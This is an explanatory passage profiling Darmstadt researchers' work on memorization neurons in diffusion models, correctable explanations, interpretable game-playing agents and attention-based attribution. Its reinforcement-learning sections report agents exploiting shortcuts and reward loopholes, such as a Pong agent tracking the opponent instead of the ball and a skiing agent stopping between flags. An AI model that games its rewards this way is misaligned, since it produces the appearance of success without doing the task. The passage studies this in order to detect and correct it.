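Here a is the neuron's activity for the memorized prompt, μ is its average for ordinary prompts and σ is the usual spread around that average. NeMo switches off the neurons with the most extreme values, then switches off more until the signs of copying disappear. Many of the neurons in this first selection are unrelated to the copying, so NeMo switches the selected neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and keeps in the selection only those whose return brings the copying back.

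The final sets were small, with a median of four neurons for prompts that reproduced a picture exactly and 21 for those that reproduced only its layout or some parts. For 28 prompts, a single neuron was enough. For the prompts that had produced exact copies, switching off the selected neurons reduced the similarity to the original pictures from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons hardly changed it. The new pictures still matched their prompts, and ordinary pictures showed no significant loss of quality even with 750 neurons off.

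A later paper, *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), co-written by two of NeMo's other authors, Adam Dziedzic and Franziska Boenisch, reported less favourable results for NeMo. The method found no neurons to switch off for some prompts and as many as 436 for others. One automatic measure of picture quality fell from 4.02 to 3.63, while another barely changed.

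Hintersdorf and Struppek also helped show that their own method, NeMo, does not remove memorized images from the model. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) searched for other text embeddings that would make the model produce the same images. The untreated model reproduced 98% of the memorized images in at least one of ten attempts. After NeMo was applied, it reproduced 20% with the original prompts but 99% with the new embeddings. The same search almost never made the model copy images it had not memorized, so the new embeddings were probably recovering stored images rather than creating them.

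This is a serious problem because the researchers had recommended NeMo for models released to the public, and anyone who has downloaded a model can feed it embeddings directly. Kowalczuk and colleagues got better results by retraining the whole model against the new embeddings, which reduced the share of reproducible images to 2% without harming picture quality.

Researchers still disagree about where memorization takes place. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that different embeddings for the same image activate the network differently, and concluded that memorization is not confined to a few neurons. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes memorization to the text embeddings. But *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) supports the view that memorization is more localized. Using a different method, it selects groups of neurons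 that include 61.4% of those NeMo found, and 77.1% of those in the early layers.

These results may conflict less than they appear to. In the original paper, Hintersdorf and colleagues had already suggested that the neurons they identified trigger the copying while other parts of the network carry it out. A few neurons could therefore link a particular prompt to an image stored across much more of the model. Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, because it is the only model with a large public list of memorized prompts. Newer models train on data with fewer duplicates and memorize less, so the findings may not apply to them.

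### Current posts

Struppek reports in *News* that he joined DFKI as a research scientist in February 2024. He later became a senior research scientist there. In November 2025 he moved to FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California. On his own page, he describes his work there as research on the robustness and safety of frontier large language models. *Finding DoRI*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, lists him at FAR.AI but notes that he did the work mainly at DFKI and TU Darmstadt.

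Hintersdorf stayed in Darmstadt. He became a research scientist in DFKI's SAINT department in 2024 and a senior one in 2025, according to the timeline on his lab page. As of May 2026, he still listed himself on his own page as a senior researcher at DFKI, with a second post in Kersting's lab.

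## Stammer, Delfosse, Deiseroth and Dhami on explanation and reasoning

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. It may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has little to do with the task. Wolfgang Stammer, Quentin Delfosse and Devendra Singh Dhami worked on models whose reasons a person can read and, if necessary, correct. Björn Deiseroth looked for a way to explain, with little extra memory, the output of large language models.

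### Correcting a model's reasons

Stammer completed his doctorate under Kersting in 2025 with the dissertation *The Value of Symbolic Concepts for AI Explanations and Interactions*. He argues on his own page that AI systems should explain their decisions using concepts that people can check, and that people should be able to respond.

One way to respond is explanatory interactive learning, which Stammer had worked on with Schramowski since 2020. It is a loop with three steps:

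1. The model makes a prediction and shows which features influenced it.
2. A person marks the features that should or should not have mattered.
3. Training continues with a penalty for relying on the wrong features.

The penalty is an extra term in the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = prediction error + r(A, e)

Here e is the model's explanation, given as importance scores, A is the person's account of what should matter, and r measures the disagreement between them. Without the penalty, a model that uses a shortcut makes few errors on the training data, so training does little to change it.

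The loop works only if the explanation shows the person what is wrong. Explanations of image classifiers are often heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) use coloured handwritten digits to show the weakness of heat maps. Each digit had its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A standard network classified all the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images. When it mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the nines' colour, the heat map highlighted the zero. This looked sensible but did not show that colour had caused the mistake.

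### CLEVR-Hans

For a harder test, the researchers built CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

The smaller version has three classes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training images the large cube is always gray, so a model can do well by looking for a large gray object. In the test images the cube's colour varies. The second class has a similar shortcut involving a metal sphere, and the third has none.

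Stammer and his co-authors compared an ordinary image classifier with a neuro-symbolic model. The neuro-symbolic model first turns the picture into a table listing each object's shape, size, material, colour and position. A second network then predicts the class from the table. The model's explanation scores each entry's importance, so a person can see which property it relied on, such as a cube's gray colour, and not just which object.

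The researchers simulated the person's corrections. They gave outlines of the relevant objects to the ordinary classifier and the true rule for each class to the neuro-symbolic model.

| Model | Accuracy with shortcut present | Accuracy with shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary classifier, corrected | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
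| Neuro-symbolic model, corrected | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Correcting the ordinary classifier's heat maps hardly helped it, even though the maps then highlighted the right objects. In a larger version of the test with seven classes, however, correcting heat maps raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

The neuro-symbolic model gained almost ten percentage points in the smaller test, but the feedback was very generous. Someone with a table of objects and the true rule for each class could write a short program to classify the scenes without the second network.

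A more realistic experiment gave the model one instruction, never to rely on the colour gray. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes count equally, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied by several points between training runs, so the size of that fall is uncertain. Still, telling a model to ignore one shortcut does not guarantee that it will use the right features.

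### Concepts without labels

The model in the CLEVR-Hans experiments could fill in its table because its first part had learned from scenes with labelled objects. Such labels are expensive to produce for real photographs. In *Neural Concept Binder*, Stammer, Wüst and colleagues (2024) tried to find the concepts in unlabelled images.

Their method represents each object with several embeddings, which capture different aspects of it. It then groups similar embeddings into clusters, and each cluster serves as a concept. A person can look at the examples in a cluster and revise the cluster if the examples do not belong together. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, can also supply corrections. The researchers report that sorting the embeddings into separate concepts did not reduce the model's performance, and that both neural networks and symbolic programs could use the result. They tested this on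 CLEVR-Sudoku, a dataset they made for the purpose.

David Steinmann, a co-author, continued this line of work with a 2025 paper on models that predict from the concepts of individual objects. Stammer left Darmstadt for the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, whose page listed him in November 2026 as a postdoc in Bernt Schiele's computer vision group. He studies how models can reason by combining small units, such as objects and relations.

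### Game-playing agents with readable decisions

Delfosse worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In his experiments the agents played old Atari video games, and the reward was usually the score. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, including Stammer, presented agents called SCoBots that choose their moves using concepts a person can read.

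A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between them, such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these numbers. The researchers convert the trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers. In a skiing game, for example, the tree showed that an agent turned right because its horizontal distance from a flag was more than 15 pixels.

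The method revealed a shortcut in Pong, a game in which the player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent. According to the decision tree, the agent based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball closely, with a correlation of 0.996 between their vertical positions. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide to its position.

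Delfosse and his colleagues then hid the opponent but left it in play. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random moves, as did those of ordinary deep agents, which learn directly from the pixels. Heat maps had not revealed this problem. For the deep agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a player that understood the game.

The researchers corrected the SCoBots' shortcut by removing the opponent from the list of objects the agents could use. The agents then played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Their average score in normal Pong was 17.5 out of a possible 21, compared with 17.2 before the correction.

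In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo. Punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. After the researchers added a reward for moving towards the baby, the SCoBots completed the level.

Extra rewards can create new problems, though. In the skiing game, the researchers tried a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so they had to add a reward for speed.

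### What readability costs

The table compares average scores in six of the nine games. For the guided SCoBots, a person removed unnecessary concepts and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
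| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

The readable agents mostly match or beat the deep agents here, but they had an advantage. They got an almost perfect list of objects from the game's memory, while the deep agents had to learn to recognise objects from pixels. In a later paper, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting call such comparisons unfair and build a version of SCoBots that starts from pixels.

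The deep agents' scores also depend heavily on the version of the games. In an older, more predictable version, the same kind of agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The researchers did not report SCoBot scores for that version, so the table cannot show that agents can generally be made readable without lowering their scores.

The decision trees depend on ready-made relations between objects. Without these relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, whereas a neural network given the same objects did clearly worse in only one. A network can work out a distance from two positions, but a decision tree has great difficulty doing so, so a person has to provide the right relations in advance. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having agents learn the meaning of relations such as "left of" or "close by".

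Agents that work with readable objects can also learn shortcuts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the games they were trained on. People generally cope well with such changes, but the agents' scores fell sharply. The lab's summary, TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, adds that agents which work with lists of objects also did badly. The main advantage of a readable agent is that a person who inspects it can find the shortcut.

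Delfosse has been a doctoral student in the lab since 2020. His lab page, *Quentin Delfosse*, still listed him as one in June 2026, and no dissertation by him appears to be public. He continues to publish with the lab. For example, he co-authored *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which concerns agents that score well without representing why their actions succeed.

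### Dhami and agents that follow logical rules

As a postdoc in the lab, Dhami worked with Delfosse and Hikaru Shindo on agents that use logical rules to make decisions. In their 2023 method, an agent's strategy is a set of weighted rules, and training adjusts the weights. A person can read which rules led to each move. In one test game, the agent has to jump over enemies while fetching a key to open a door.

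BlendRL, a 2025 follow-up, combines rules written by a language model with a neural network that can take over when the rules leave something out. In the lab's example, the rules omit the agent's ability to shoot, so the network takes control when enemies come close. This makes the agent more capable, but a person can no longer read the reasons for all of its moves.

In *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (2026), Ye, Chau and colleagues, including Delfosse, use logic only at the start of training. They argue that applying explicit rules during play is slow and hard to adapt to games with continuous controls. In their method, hand-written rules choose between skills the agent has already learned, such as climbing, while a neural network learns alongside them. The researchers then remove the rules, and the network continues to train on the ordinary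 game.

They tested this on Kangaroo. Three standard types of agent never reached the second floor in 30 test runs each, although they scored around 14,000 points. With the new pretraining, two of the three types reached the top floor in every run, and the third reached it in half. But in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, all three types scored lower after pretraining than their standard versions.

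The finished agent is an ordinary neural network, so it lacks the readable decisions that exposed the shortcut in Pong. The researchers also knew about the trap in Kangaroo before they wrote the rules. Their method is therefore promising for avoiding a known shortcut but would not help much in finding an unknown one.

Dhami also worked on visual reasoning. He co-authored a 2025 study, with Antonia Wüst as first author, that tested vision-language models on Bongard puzzles, in which the solver has to say what distinguishes one group of simple drawings from another. The study predates today's models, so it is a poor guide to how well they would do. Wüst, Dhami and Stammer followed it with a 2026 paper on expressing visual concepts as programs. Dhami may since have moved to Eindhoven University of Technology, but this is unconfirmed.

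### Deiseroth and AtMan

Deiseroth did his doctoral research while employed at Aleph Alpha, which needed explanations for models with billions of parameters. Many existing methods calculate backwards through the whole network to measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output. This takes about twice as much memory as running the model, which is expensive for a company that runs it for many customers.

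Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, avoid the backward calculation. A transformer uses attention scores to determine how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. AtMan reduces these scores for one word at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes:

influence of word i = L(answer, with word i suppressed) − L(answer)

L is the model's prediction error for the answer, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. In the researchers' example, the input is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the answer is "fries". The error is 1.72 before any word is suppressed. Suppressing "burgers" has by far the largest effect, with a score of 14.2, so AtMan identifies it as the most important word. AtMan suppresses a word by multiplying its attention scores by 0.1, which worked better in the researchers' tests than removing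 the word completely.

The model divides a picture into patches, and an object such as a panda usually covers several of them. If AtMan suppresses only one, the model can still recognise the panda from the rest, so for pictures, AtMan also suppresses patches with similar embeddings.

The researchers compared AtMan with other methods on questions about short texts and on descriptions of photographs. The scores below, out of 100, measure how precisely each method picked out the words or image areas that people had marked as relevant.

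| Method | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Input × Gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| GradCAM | not tested | 55.2 |

AtMan has a clear lead on images. On text, it is only one point ahead of Chefer, a method designed for transformers, and Chefer was slightly better at finding all the marked words. AtMan's bigger advantage is its low memory use, which is barely more than that of an ordinary run of the model. In one comparison, it could explain the output of a 34-billion-parameter model within 80 gigabytes of memory, and Chefer could not.

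AtMan is slower, though, because it has to run the model again for each word or patch. Explaining a picture took one to three seconds of computing, roughly ten times as long as with Chefer. A company with spare processors can shorten the wait by doing many of these runs at once.

Agreement with people's markings is an imperfect test of an explanation. If a model uses a shortcut, an accurate explanation should highlight the shortcut and would get a low score. Deiseroth and his colleagues reduced this problem by choosing tasks in which the model mainly has to find information in the input. AtMan also has an advantage over methods that only inspect the network, because it changes the processing and observes the effect. But on pictures it still produces a kind of heat map, which can show that a cube mattered but not whether the model used the cube's shape or colour.

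Deiseroth's other main contribution, T-Free (2024), changes how a language model represents words. Most models use a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and tends to work less well for languages that were rare in the text used to build it. T-Free represents a word by its overlapping groups of three letters, such as "hou", "ous" and "use" in "house". Related words share many of these groups, so the model needs less space to store them. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's page *Björn Deiseroth*, T-Free achieved competitive results with over 85% fewer parameters in the layers that represent words, and made it easier to adapt a model to another language.

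It is unclear whether Deiseroth has finished his doctorate, as no dissertation by him appears to be public. He co-authored a 2026 paper on Aleph Alpha's German training data, but that does not establish where he works now.

Ruben Härle, who works on the Soofi language model in Kersting's team, studies how to explain what happens inside language models. In 2025 he led a study of monosemanticity, the degree to which one internal feature of a model corresponds to one concept. A feature that responds to both insults and football scores would be hard to interpret, and switching it off could have unwanted effects. Härle and Stammer also helped write *ActivationReasoning*, a 2026 conference paper on applying logical rules to a model's internal activity.
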